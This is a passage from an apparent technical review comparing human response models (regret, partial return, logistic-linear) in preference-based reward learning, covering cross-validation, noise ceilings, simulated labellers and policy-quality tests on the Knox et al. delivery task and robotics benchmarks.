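Cross-validation can hold out single answers, whole people, all the answers to a pair, or whole tasks, and each choice tests something different. Knox and colleagues report using 10-fold cross-validation but do not mention any grouping, so they most likely split single answers at random. In that case, almost every held-out answer came from a person whose other answers helped to fit the model. The model was often also fitted to someone else's answer to the same pair, since 567 of the 1,812 answers repeat a pair that already had one.

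That is a minor problem for the models in this study, because a single scale cannot capture any one person's habits. By a standard approximation, estimating one more parameter from about 1,630 answers raises the held-out loss by roughly 0.0003, whereas the logistic-linear model's two extra parameters lowered it by 0.025. The approximation assumes independent answers, but the difference is large enough that this hardly matters.

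Splitting the answers to a pair across folds would matter a great deal for a flexible model. A neural network such as the one in *Preference Transformer* could memorize that people tend to pick the left segment of a particular pair, and then get credit for predicting the next person's answer to it. To compare such a network with regret, researchers should keep all the answers to a pair in the same fold, and preferably test it on segments from a part of the map that it has not seen.

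Holding out all of some people's choices would test whether a scale and a set of weights carry over to someone new. An engineer needs to know this if one group of people provides the data and another uses the product. Holding out whole tasks would test whether the ranking depends on the map, but this test isn't possible with the 2022 data, which come from one map with one set of rewards.

### The need to know the true reward

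All of these losses depend on the assumption that the subjects judged the segments by the rewards in the instructions. The survey shows that the subjects understood those rewards, but not that they adopted them. They received a flat $5, however much the van earned. Someone might know that a roadblock costs only a dollar and still dislike seeing the van drive into one, or might prefer a tidy route to a slightly cheaper one. The test would then use the wrong reward, which would raise the loss of even a correct model of how people compare segments.

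Such private tastes may affect the models unequally. Suppose a person finds roadblocks five times as bad as the instructions say. The partial return of a segment is then wrong only if the van hits a roadblock during it. The segment's regret can be wrong even if it contains no roadblock, because the best route onwards may be different. The regret model still predicted people's choices better, which makes the result somewhat more convincing.

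The need to know the person's reward function also limits where researchers can run the test. In most applications nobody knows it, and the test loses much of its power if researchers have to learn the rewards from the same choices.

### How well any model could do

A loss of 0.573 is hard to judge without knowing the lowest loss anyone could achieve. People disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves, so even a perfect model cannot predict every answer. If a share p of people pick segment A from a pair, the best possible prediction is p itself, and the lowest possible mean loss on that pair is

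−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The lowest expected log loss a model can reach on a pair, in nats, is 0.693 if people are evenly split, 0.611 if they split 70 to 30, 0.500 for 80 to 20, and 0.325 for 90 to 10. The average of this minimum over all the pairs is the noise ceiling, the best performance possible given how inconsistent the answers are.

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, turn this idea into a measure for theories of human behaviour in general. They argue that predictive accuracy alone cannot tell us how good a theory is, because a poor score may come from a bad theory or from noisy behaviour. Their measure, completeness, is the share of the achievable improvement that a theory delivers:

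completeness = (naive loss − model's loss) / (naive loss − lowest achievable loss)

A model that does no better than the naive prediction has a completeness of 0%, and a model that reaches the lowest achievable loss has 100%. For the delivery task, the natural naive prediction is 0.5 for every pair. Nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, but it cannot be much above 0.548, since the logistic-linear model achieved that on held-out answers. The table shows completeness for different assumed values of the lowest achievable loss.

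| Assumed lowest loss | Partial return | Regret | Logistic-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.548 (logistic-linear is already perfect) | 50% | 83% | 100% |
| 0.500 (people split 80 to 20 on every pair) | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| 0.325 (people split 90 to 10 on every pair) | 20% | 33% | 39% |

The ranking is the same in every row, and regret's improvement is always about 1.6 times that of partial return. The rows differ in how much remains to be explained. In the top row, regret is nearly as good as a model can get. In the bottom row, regret leaves two thirds of what is predictable about people's choices unexplained, and a very different model might do much better.

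To find out which row is right, researchers need several answers to the same pair, and the delivery data have about one and a half on average. Even two answers to every pair would not be enough, because populations with different lowest achievable losses can agree equally often. If people split 80 to 20 on every pair, two random people agree 68% of the time. They also agree 68% of the time if everyone gives the same answer on 36% of the pairs and people choose at random on the rest. The lowest achievable loss is 0.50 in the first population and 0.44 in the second. Researchers could distinguish the two with ten or twenty answers to each of a few hundred pairs.

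The ceiling also depends on what information the model is given. Suppose 80% of people always pick A from a certain pair and 20% always pick B. A model given only the pair can't get its expected log loss below 0.500 nats, but a model also given the person's identity could get it to zero. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore define the best achievable performance for a fixed set of measured features. A theory with low completeness needs a better formula for the same features, while a theory that is nearly complete but still predicts poorly needs new features. For response models, the obvious new feature is the person's identity. Asking the same person the same question twice would show how much this feature could improve predictions.

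Completeness, like the raw loss, depends on the choice of questions. Fudenberg and colleagues find that it varies across the experiments they consider, so a value from the delivery task would hold only for pairs chosen in a similar way.

A high score is also less impressive if the model could have fitted almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) reports both completeness and restrictiveness, which measures how much conceivable behaviour a model rules out. A regret model with a single positive scale is much more restrictive than a network that can weight each moment freely, because it rules out every pattern in which people usually pick the segment with more regret.

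Fitting the scale afterwards is a mild form of the same flexibility. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) calls the usual measure fitted completeness, because it scores a theory at its best-fitting parameter values, and proposes a probabilistic version that scores the theory under a distribution of values. A theory that allows many badly fitting values then scores lower. The regret model, for example, did well on the van segments above with k = 0.35 but worse than guessing with k = 1, the value that researchers usually assume.

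### Later human data

The most useful later data come from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the 2022 study. Their experiments tried to influence how people choose, but each included a control group. For these groups, they report how often people picked the segment that each model predicts when its noise is removed. This measure doesn't account for how strongly a model predicts a choice, but it has no scale to fit and so needs no held-out data.

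| Control group | Subjects | Partial return correct | Regret correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery task, large group | 50 | 48.6% | 55.9% |
| Delivery task, first small group | 10 | 53.7% | 68.8% |
| Delivery task, second small group | 9 | 54.8% | 69.9% |
| Space task | 10 | 60.0% | 72.9% |

Regret is ahead in all four groups, but the large group may consist largely of the 2022 data, since it has the same number of subjects (50) and second-round pairs (375) and a similar number of first-round pairs. The teaching may also have nudged these subjects towards regret. While they practised, the screen displayed the van's "opportunity cost", which is its regret, and they later had to say which segment "shows better behavior". Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that they used the 2022 study's teaching method for this group, so if the earlier subjects saw the same display, it may have nudged them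 too.

The small groups are better evidence on this point. Their practice screens showed only the score so far, which is the partial return, and they were simply asked which path they preferred. Any push from this teaching would have been towards partial return, yet regret's lead was larger than in the large group. Most of their segments also consisted of random moves, so the lead does not depend on the researchers picking pairs on which the models disagree. The space task looked different and had different rewards, with −5 for an ordinary move and −100 for the worst ending, so the result extends beyond a single reward function.

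However, all of this evidence comes from 29 subjects, and the filtering was again severe. In the two small delivery groups, the researchers removed 20 of 39 subjects, partly for preferring the worst possible ending. The two segments of each pair also started from the same cell, so regret gives the same predictions as expected return. These groups therefore confirm that people care where a segment ends, but do not show whether people allow for a head start, where the 2022 subjects differed most from the regret model.

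Other recent work questions details of the regret model without reviving partial return. Dandekar and colleagues found that simple interventions can change people's beliefs about an agent's abilities, which affect their preferences. The optimal values that Knox and colleagues put into the regret model may therefore be wrong for people who expect the van to make mistakes, and values that reflect lower expectations might predict the same answers better. *SP3O* (2026), a method for learning from segment preferences without a reward model, still cites the 2022 study as the challenge to partial return. It proposes a response model between partial return and regret, which accounts for what follows an action but assumes that people know less about the task than the regret model requires.

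## Testing with simulated labellers

Simulated labellers can answer thousands of comparisons at almost no cost, and researchers know exactly how these labellers choose, which they never know about human subjects.

### The procedure

The simulated labeller compares pairs of segments according to one response model, the generator. A learning program, the learner, assumes its own response model and fits a reward function to the answers. The researchers then compute an optimal policy for the learned rewards and measure its return under the true rewards.

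Knox and colleagues put this return on a scale where moving at random scores 0 and an optimal policy scores 1, and count anything above 0.9 as near-optimal. Scores can fall far below 0, because a van that never reaches the destination keeps accumulating penalties as it moves.

The labeller can be noiseless, always picking the higher-scoring segment, or it can sample its answers from the model's probabilities. For the two van segments from earlier, a noiseless regret labeller always picks the one heading towards the destination, and a regret labeller that samples picks it 98% of the time.

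In a matched design, the generator and the learner use the same response model. The result shows how well learning would work if people followed that model exactly and the researchers knew it, which helps researchers decide how they would like people to answer. In a crossed design, the two models differ, so the result shows how much damage a wrong assumption does. Researchers can use this to decide what to assume when nobody knows how people answer.

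### Regret and partial return on their own labels

Knox and colleagues ran a matched comparison on 100 randomly generated variants of the delivery task. The variants differed in grid size, in the number of good, bad and failure cells, and in the rewards for bad and terminal cells. Each segment started in a random cell and consisted of three random moves. A partial return labeller and a regret labeller compared the same pairs of segments, and each learner used only the answers generated by its own model. The table counts the tasks in which each model led to a near-optimal policy.

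| Preferences | Both models | Only regret | Only partial return | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31 | 20 | 10 | 39 |
| 30 | 66 | 17 | 7 | 10 |
| 100 | 72 | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| 300 | 83 | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 88 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

With 100 preferences, the regret model succeeded in 90 tasks and the partial return model in 80. With 3,000, they succeeded in 96 and 91. Knox and colleagues don't say whether these counts come from noiseless or sampled answers, but the regret model did better at every dataset size with both types of answers.

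Success counts alone seem to be weak evidence for the lead at 3,000 preferences. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 would occur by chance about 23% of the time. The returns are stronger evidence. A paired test on them favoured the regret model at p < 0.05 in 12 of the 14 combinations of dataset size and noise, all except the two with only three preferences.

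Regret probably leads because each of its answers contains more information. Three random moves often cross only ordinary road. A partial return labeller is then indifferent, while a regret labeller favours the van that got closer to the destination, so the learner can infer roughly where the destination is.

This also explains why segment length matters. Knox and colleagues varied it on 30 grids. With noiseless labels, longer segments clearly helped partial return but had no significant effect on regret, and the two models performed about equally well when segments were 20 moves long. A longer segment contains more of a decision's consequences, so partial return can include more of them.

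The partial return learner also relied on pairs in which a segment reaches a terminal cell before its last move. If all segments make the same number of moves, changing the reward for every move from −1 to +1 adds the same amount to both sides of each comparison, so the labels stay the same. But a van that earns 1 per move does best by never finishing its delivery. Removing the pairs with early endings made the partial return learner worse but did not affect the regret learner.

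The regret learner also had a handicap. It estimated optimal values from a library of policies, each optimal for a randomly drawn reward function. The researchers removed any policy that was optimal for the true rewards, since nobody would have such a policy in a real application.

### Tasks with a gamble

The difference between the models is much larger when outcomes depend on chance. Knox and colleagues built 5-by-5 grids with one safe cell, which gives a reward of 50, and one to seven risky cells, which give a high or low reward with equal probability. The episode ends when the van enters either kind of cell. The researchers tried four combinations of high and low rewards, using ten grids for each combination and 3,000 pairs per grid.

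| High reward | Low reward | Average | Partial return, noiseless labels | Partial return, sampled labels | Regret, either kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −50 | −24.5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 1,000 | −50 | 475 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 | −1 | 49.5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 | −1,000 | −450 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Partial return succeeded with both kinds of labels only where the task was easy for it. When the rewards are 1 and −50, both outcomes are worse than the safe cell, so ranking the outcomes is enough to choose correctly. When they are 100 and −1, the gamble is worth almost the same as the safe cell, so the van's choice hardly matters.

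In the other two rows, the learner has to know how large the rewards are. A noiseless partial return labeller whose high reward is 1,000 prefers winning to the safe cell and the safe cell to losing. A labeller whose high reward is 60 gives the same answers, so the learner cannot tell from the labels which labeller it has. But with a high reward of 60, the gamble is worth 5 on average, and the van should avoid it. A regret labeller with a high reward of 1,000 prefers entering the risky cell even when the van loses, so the learner can get the right decision directly from that answer.

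Sampled labels can in principle reveal the size of a reward, because a labeller makes more mistakes when the gap between two segments is small. With a gap of 2, it picks the worse segment 12% of the time. With a gap of 50, it does so about once in 5 × 10²¹ answers, so a dataset of 3,000 contains no mistakes of this kind. The ten successes with sampled labels in the last row therefore probably came from details of the fitting, not from noisy answers about the gamble.

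### Learning from the other model's labels

Knox and colleagues then crossed the two models on deterministic grids. From best to worst, the four combinations were:

| Labels generated by | Learner assumes |
|---|---|
| Regret | Regret |
| Partial return | Partial return |
| Regret | Partial return |
| Partial return | Regret |

Each learner did better with labels generated by the preference model it assumes. Labels from the other model hurt the regret learner more, moving it from the best result to the worst, while the partial return learner fell only from second to third.

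The van example suggests why. A partial return labeller has no preference between driving two cells towards the destination and driving two cells away. A learner that assumes regret can fit this indifference only with rewards that make both directions equally good, so that the destination isn't worth reaching. In the opposite case, a regret labeller favours vans that approach the destination, and a learner that assumes partial return fits this by giving higher rewards to cells near the destination. Those rewards are wrong, but a van that follows them may well reach the destination.

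In this experiment, wrongly assuming partial return thus did less harm than wrongly assuming regret. That doesn't make partial return the better assumption, because the regret learner still did better on regret labels. Knox and colleagues aren't worried by the regret learner's weakness, since people do not seem to choose by partial return. That is reasonable for the mismatch they tested. However, their own subjects gave the start of a segment only about half the weight that regret gives it. We can't tell how much that kind of mismatch hurts performance from an experiment in which each labeller used only partial return or only regret.

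### Biased behaviour can be informative

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied a much wider range of mismatches. Their simulated people demonstrate behaviour instead of comparing clips, and the learner infers a reward function from these demonstrations.

The researchers started from the Bellman update, the formula with which a planner calculates the value of a state:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

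For each action, the planner adds the expected reward to the discounted value of the next state, then keeps the highest total. Changing one part of this formula produces one bias. Replacing the maximum with a softer average simulates a person who chooses noisily (Boltzmann rationality). Inflating the probability of good outcomes simulates an optimist, and lowering the discount factor γ simulates someone short-sighted. Chan and colleagues built eight such biases and varied the strength of each.

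They tested the eight biases on 20 small random tasks with 64 candidate reward functions. The learner watched up to 30 steps of behaviour and used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each candidate. Its loss was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. When the learner knew the bias, it learned more about the reward function from biased behaviour than from optimal behaviour for seven of the eight biases, each at one or more strengths. The exception was a bias that compresses large gains and losses and can weight losses more heavily.

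A driving simulation shows how this can happen. There were four candidate reward functions, so guessing gives a loss of ln 4, or 1.39. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever the reward function was, and the learner's loss stayed at 1.38. A driver who planned only three steps ahead drove worse, but their driving depended more on the reward function, because they would leave the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them. This reduced the loss to 0.69, the expected loss if the learner could rule out half the candidates.

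Noise can help for a similar reason. An optimal person always picks the better of two actions, whether it is better by 1 or by 10. A Boltzmann-rational person with a rationality coefficient of 1 picks it 73% of the time when it is better by 1 and nearly always when it is better by 10, so we can infer the size of the difference from how often they make mistakes. Chan and colleagues prove that in some tasks optimal behaviour contains no information about the reward function, while Boltzmann-rational behaviour identifies it completely.

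All these benefits require the learner to have the right model. When it assumed Boltzmann rationality and the simulated person had some other bias, its loss could be higher than if it had ignored the behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they cannot see a large one further off, and the learner infers that they value the two about equally. The loss can be higher because a misled learner can give a wrong candidate high probability. With 64 candidates, ignoring the evidence gives a loss of 4.2, but a learner that settles on the wrong candidate and leaves the true one a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a loss of 6.9. Assuming the wrong model increased the loss by much more than the loss varied between biases when the learner modelled them correctly.

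In many cases, a learner that modelled the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did a learner that modelled one form of short-sightedness as another.

These results come from demonstrations, and mostly from tasks small enough for exact calculation, so the numbers do not apply to people who compare clips, though the mechanism probably does. In the gamble above, for example, the size of the high reward affects a regret labeller's preferences between a risky cell and a safe one, but not those of a noiseless partial return labeller.

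### The scripted teachers of *B-Pref*

In robotics, most work with simulated labellers has been about careless answers. The usual reference is the 2021 benchmark *B-Pref*. Earlier studies had tested their methods on a perfect teacher that always picks the segment with the higher partial return. *B-Pref* keeps this teacher and adds five others, each differing from it in one way.

| Teacher | How it answers |
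|---|---|
| Perfect | Picks the segment with the higher partial return |
| Random | Samples from the logistic rule with a rationality coefficient of 1 |
| Short-sighted | Counts a reward k steps before the end of the segment 0.9ᵏ times |
| Mistaken | Gives the opposite of the perfect teacher's answer 10% of the time |
| Skipping | Declines to answer if both partial returns are below a threshold |
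| Indifferent | Answers "same" if the partial returns differ by less than a threshold |

In a segment of 50 steps, the short-sighted teacher's last ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight. The random teacher is more reliable on some tasks than on others, because its coefficient is fixed while the size of the rewards varies. The thresholds rise as the robot improves, which makes the teacher more demanding. Each threshold is a tenth of what the current policy earns on average in a stretch of the same length as the segment. If the policy earns 400 in an episode of 1,000 steps, an average segment of 50 steps earns 20, so the threshold is 2.

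The researchers tested two algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. PrefPPO is Christiano and colleagues' method with a newer reinforcement learning algorithm. PEBBLE first lets the robot explore varied behaviour without feedback, and it recalculates the rewards of all past experience whenever the reward model changes. Both did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and indifferent teachers, which never give a wrong answer. Both often did poorly with the random and mistaken teachers, although PEBBLE was better than PrefPPO in most tasks.

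The skipping and indifferent teachers were more useful than the perfect one on the four-legged robot. This is plausibly because the perfect teacher picks a winner however small the difference, and the learner treats every pick as evidence of a real difference.

All six teachers judge a clip only by the rewards within it, and the learner also assumes partial return. *B-Pref* therefore tests robustness to noise much more than robustness to a wrong segment statistic. An algorithm could do well with all six teachers and still fail with people who care where a clip ends.

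### Filtering out mistakes

The mistaken teacher has had the most influence on later work. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, cite the damage it did as their motivation, and propose to detect wrong labels by their high loss under the reward model. If the model gives every correct answer a probability of at least 0.9, its loss is at most 0.11 on a correct label and at least 2.3 on a flipped one. The algorithm trains on labels with a loss below one threshold, reverses those above a second, higher threshold, and leaves out the rest. It sets the lower threshold less strictly early in training, when the robot's behaviour is still changing quickly and even correct labels can have a high loss. Cheng and colleagues report that this worked considerably better than earlier methods when the labels were noisy.

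The filter is sensible if surprising answers are mistakes, as they are by design with this teacher. With people, a surprising answer can also mean that the response model is wrong. If someone prefers a clip with a lower partial return because it ends in a better position, the algorithm may discard or reverse a deliberate, informative answer, and a test with the mistaken teacher cannot detect this problem.

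*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses simulated teachers whose error rate is not uniform but depends on features of the behaviour, such as how similar the two clips are. It uses these teachers to test a denoising algorithm designed for uniform noise. It does not establish how often real people make such errors.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still uses the older kind of noise. It simulates several users with different tastes, then applies the noise scheme from *B-Pref* at two levels, which change 16% and 28% of the labels. Other recent labellers use a different segment statistic. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) generates labels for pairs of actions from their optimal advantages, which is the regret model for one-step segments. Two algorithms with good results on "simulated preferences" may therefore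 have learned from labellers that would label the same pair differently.

### Comparing scripted labels with human ones

Some studies run the same algorithm on labels from a script and on labels from people. In the most recent, *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average score over seven datasets was 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones. The whole difference comes from two datasets of a walking robot, where the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8 and from 66.3 to 59.4. On the other five, the average was 75.2 with scripted labels and 75.6 with human ones.

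Earlier comparisons mostly found small differences too. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) reports that crowd-sourced labels were competitive with scripted ones in most of its environments. In Atari games, Christiano and colleagues found that human labels usually did as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of simulated labels. A set of human labels was often about as useful as a simulated set 40% smaller. In the game Qbert, however, the agent never got past the first level with human labels, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

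Human labels sometimes give better results than simulated ones. In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023), a robot in a simulated kitchen learned better from 2,678 labels given by 109 non-experts than from synthetic labels, possibly because the reward function behind the synthetic labels was too simple. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) found that one of its baseline methods did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones, while results for the other methods it discusses changed little. A ranking of algorithms based on scripted labels may therefore not hold for human ones.

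Agents can score similarly with human and scripted labels even when people and the script give different answers. In *MENTOR* (2024), human and synthetic labels disagreed on 10% to 20% of comparisons, yet the agents learned at comparable rates. In *B-Pref*, the mistaken teacher did serious damage with only 10% of its labels wrong. The tasks and algorithms differ, so the comparison is loose, but people may depart from the script mostly on close pairs, where the answer matters little. That would explain the different results, since the mistaken teacher gets obvious pairs wrong as often as close ones.

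Two other studies found that people's judgements differ systematically from the reward function. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants rated whole stretches of behaviour instead of comparing pairs. Unlike the simulated ratings, theirs often differed for behaviour with similar returns, but the resulting policies differed only slightly. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips, with each clip's return displayed above it as a tiebreaker. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower return, because behaviour that scores well can look clumsy.

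These benchmarks score a policy with the same reward function that produced the scripted labels. If people dislike a fast but ungainly walk and the robot learns to avoid it, its score drops even though it has learned what they wanted. The walking robot's lower scores could reflect careless labels, a wrong response model or a different idea of good walking, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

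### What a simulation can establish

A simulation provides no evidence that people answer the way the simulated labellers do. The regret model would have done just as well on the 100 random grids even if people never compared clips by regret.

The main argument for simulations is that researchers know the right answer only in a simulation. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers cannot assign a bias to a human subject, and that people have several biases at once, some of them not yet discovered. Researchers also cannot look up a subject's true reward function to check what the learner inferred. They would have to work it out from the subject's behaviour or statements, which requires assumptions about the biases they are studying. If those assumptions were wrong, the check would be wrong too without anyone noticing. Teaching subjects a reward function, as in the delivery study, avoids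 this problem only to the extent that subjects adopt that function.

This is a good reason to use simulations to find out whether a method can work and why it fails, but a poor reason to prefer one response model as a description of people. A matched result can still be useful in practice if people can learn to answer the way the model assumes, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to teach them.

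Researchers can also make simulated labellers more realistic by basing them on human data. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) does this for language models by using a large reward model trained on human feedback to score two responses, then sampling a choice between them from the Bradley-Terry model. This labeller's tastes are far more complex than a hand-written reward function, but it still chooses by the logistic rule, so the simulation cannot show what happens when people depart from that rule. For the delivery task, researchers could instead generate labels with the weights fitted to the 2022 subjects, whose choices fell between regret and expected return, and compare the learners on those labels. The true rewards would still be known, and the mismatch would be closer to one that occurs in people.

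## Testing by the quality of the resulting policy

Engineers care about a response model mostly because of the behaviour it leads to. Researchers therefore train policies on real people's answers under each rival model and score the results. On the delivery task, regret and partial return both led to near-optimal driving when the learner had about 180 answers or more. With fewer answers, regret did so more often than partial return. A comparison that used neural networks found much larger differences between response models, but it changed the type of network along with the response model.

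### From people's answers to a score

Knox and colleagues followed the same steps for each response model. They started with a reward function that had six unknown weights, enough for one each for ordinary road, brick, coins, roadblocks, sheep and the destination. They then fitted the weights to people's answers, using each answer twice, the second time with the two segments swapped, so that the fit could not favour one side.

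The researchers then planned the van's actions with value iteration, a standard algorithm that repeatedly updates each cell's value from those of its neighbours until the values settle. This gives the best action in each cell. The van followed these actions, choosing at random between equally good ones. The researchers scored the driving with the true rewards, which the learner never saw, and averaged the return over all the starting cells.

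An error in the learned weights lowers the score only if it changes a decision. Suppose the learned weights are all correct except the one for brick, which gives a penalty of 1.2 per cell instead of 2. If the van can either cross three brick cells or take a detour over five ordinary ones, it crosses the brick, because the learned penalty is 3.6 for the brick and 5 for the detour. The true penalty for the brick is 6, so the van scores 1 point less than it would have on the detour. On a map without such a choice, the same error would not lower the score.

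Raw returns are hard to compare across maps, because a large map costs more to cross. The normalised return solves this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over random driving the policy achieves:

normalised return = (V^π − V^U) / (V\* − V^U)

Here V^π is the average return of the learned policy, V^U that of a van moving at random, and V\* that of an optimal policy. As in the simulations, random driving scores 0, optimal driving scores 1, and near-optimal means a score above 0.9.

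Knox and colleagues printed the formula with V\* alone in the denominator, probably by mistake. An optimal policy would then score 1 − V^U/V\*, which equals 1 only if random driving has an average return of zero. Suppose V\* is 40 and V^U is −60. Under the printed formula, an optimal policy scores 2.5, and a van with an average return of −24 scores 0.9. With V\* − V^U in the denominator, a van needs an average return of 30 to score 0.9. The researchers describe 1.0 as optimal performance and 0.999 as close to it, so they presumably used the second formula.

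### Results with human answers

Knox and colleagues randomly divided the 1,812 answers into training sets of equal size, varying the number of sets from one, with all the answers, to 100, with about 18 answers each. They fitted both models to every set.

| Training sets | Answers in each | Which model led to near-optimal driving | p-value for the difference in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,812 | Both, always | Not tested |
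| 2 | 906 | Both, always | Not tested |
| 5 | 362 | Both, always | 0.043 |
| 10 | 181 | Both, always | 0.028 |
| 20 | 91 | Regret more often | 0.007 |
| 50 | 36 | Regret more often | 0.003 |
| 100 | 18 | Regret more often | 0.076 |

The p-values come from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the two models' scores on the same training sets. The researchers first raised every score below −1 to −1, since it hardly matters how much worse than random a van performs.

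The results for small sets are the most useful in practice, because human answers are expensive. Subjects in the study gave about 36 answers each on average, so an engineer learning one person's rewards in a single session would have about that many. But the 36-answer sets included answers from many people, so we can't tell from them how well either model would learn from one person.

With larger sets, the regret model's advantage was consistent but small. It scored higher in 15 of the 18 sets with 181 answers or more, but both models always scored above 0.9. With the returns in the example above, a difference of 0.01 in score is a difference of 1 in return per trip, the value of one coin.

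The p-value of 0.043 slightly overstates the certainty of the result for five sets. It matches the value from a normal approximation, which is inaccurate for so few pairs. If the two models were equally good, one of them would win all five comparisons 1 time in 16, so an exact test cannot give a p-value below 0.0625. The tests in different rows reuse the same answers, so they are not independent.

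All of these results include the second round of answers, without which partial return led to worse driving than random moves.

### The same rewards on other maps

Learned rewards can work on one map and still have errors that do not show up there, as in the brick example. Knox and colleagues therefore tested the learned weights on 100 randomly generated maps with the same true rewards.

The two models did about equally well after learning from sets of 18, 181, 906 or 1,812 answers, and regret did better at the other three sizes. After learning from sets of 91 or 362 answers, partial return failed to reach near-optimal driving about twice as often as regret. However, none of the differences in mean score was statistically significant (p > 0.2), and the researchers do not claim that regret is superior here.

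A lack of data may be part of the reason. Each training set counted as one observation, its average score over the 100 maps, so the largest sets provided only one or two observations. But the sets of 18 answers provided 100 observations and the sets of 36 provided 50, so a large and consistent advantage would probably have shown up there. The pattern across sizes also looks partly like chance, because a real advantage should not disappear at 181 answers and return at 362. The evidence that regret leads to better policies from human answers therefore comes mainly from the map on which people gave those answers.

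### Did the best predictor lead to the best policy?

The logistic-linear model, which weights the start value, partial return and end value separately, predicted the subjects' answers best. Knox and colleagues seem to report in an appendix that the regret model led to better driving, but the evidence is unclear. If it did, the likelihood test and the policy test would disagree in the same study.

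In the text, they introduce plots of policy results for two additional models, expected return and logistic-linear. They write that regret matches or outperforms "both other preference models" for every division of the data, whether the standard is near-optimal driving or just better than random. But their captions mention only expected return as an addition. The word "both" also fits the captions better, since adding expected return alone would mean the plots compare regret with two other models, while adding logistic-linear as well would make it three. The result therefore seems reliable for expected return, but the plots may not have included logistic-linear.

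For the likelihood test, the researchers fitted the logistic-linear model's three weights using the true rewards. In a policy test, the learner does not know the rewards, so it has to take the weights from an earlier study or fit them together with the rewards. If it fits both, it can set the weights on the start and end values to zero, which turns the model into partial return, with all of that model's problems. It is therefore quite possible that the logistic-linear model predicts best but leads to worse driving, though the study does not establish this.

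The expected return model, by contrast, has a policy result but no published held-out loss. Of these models, only regret and partial return have clear results on both tests, and regret did better on both.

### Preference Transformer

On the delivery map, a program can find an almost exactly optimal plan for any reward function. Kim and colleagues compared response models in a setting closer to robotics, where neural networks learn both the rewards and the policy. Of their twelve datasets of recorded behaviour, four were for a four-legged robot in a maze, four for walking and hopping robots, and four for robot arms that handle objects.

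The researchers labelled the clips themselves, because they considered crowd workers' answers too noisy for such tasks. They compared between 100 and 1,000 pairs per dataset, which took them at most ten minutes for eight of the datasets and one to two hours for each of the rest. They then trained three reward models on the same human labels:

- The partial return model used a standard network, in which each reward depends only on the current state and action.
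- The equal-weights model used a network with a memory, so rewards could depend on earlier steps, but every step still counted equally.
- Preference Transformer also let some steps count for more than others.

The researchers then trained a policy on each learned reward function with an algorithm called Implicit Q-Learning, using only the recorded behaviour. They repeated this eight times and scored the policies by the benchmark's own reward or by their success rate.

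| Average score | True reward | Partial return | History, equal weights | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 58.79 | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 |
| Walking and hopping | 84.37 | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 |
| Robot arms | 78.56 | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 |

The arm scores are success rates in percent. The other scores are scaled so that random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100, so a policy that does better than the expert scores above 100.

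Preference Transformer scored highest of the three learned rewards on nine of the twelve datasets, but its lead varied greatly. It was large in the mazes. Among the walking and hopping robots, about 86% of its lead over partial return came from one hopping dataset, on which it scored 84.54 and partial return scored 11.56. On the robot arms, it led on three datasets, each time by less than the variation between runs, and came last on a fourth.

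We can't tell from these scores whether Kim and colleagues are right about how people compare clips, because the type of network changed along with the response model. Training the same transformer with every step of a clip weighted equally would isolate the effect of uneven weighting.

The results with simulated labels are another reason for caution. The researchers repeated the comparison with a labeller that always picked the clip with the higher partial return, and Preference Transformer did well there too. Partial return was the correct segment statistic for those labels, so Preference Transformer cannot have succeeded by describing the labeller better. The researchers suspect that it used the history to produce a better-shaped reward, which gives the agent more useful guidance during the task.

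Some evidence points the other way. The two simpler models did worse with human labels than with simulated ones, while Preference Transformer did well with both. In one maze example, the human labellers considered which way the robot was heading, but the simulated labeller did not. This suggests that the human answers depended on something the simpler models could not represent well, though that could be the history rather than the uneven weights.

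### Learning a policy without a reward model

The regret model is hard to use with large networks because the optimal values change whenever the learner updates its rewards. Hejna and colleagues derived contrastive preference learning from the regret model in 2023, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe it as a way to avoid this problem. It learns a policy directly from people's choices, without separately estimating the optimal values.

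This works because a policy can contain the same information as the optimal advantage. Suppose the agent gets a small bonus for keeping its behaviour varied, scaled by a constant α. The optimal policy then gives better actions a higher probability, and the two quantities are related by

A\*(s, a) = α ln π\*(a | s)

The regret model scores a segment by adding up the optimal advantages of its actions. Replacing each advantage gives

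f = α Σ ln π(a_t | s_t)

The score now depends only on the policy, so the cross-entropy loss can train the policy itself. If α is 1, the formula for the choice probability becomes especially simple:

P(A over B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

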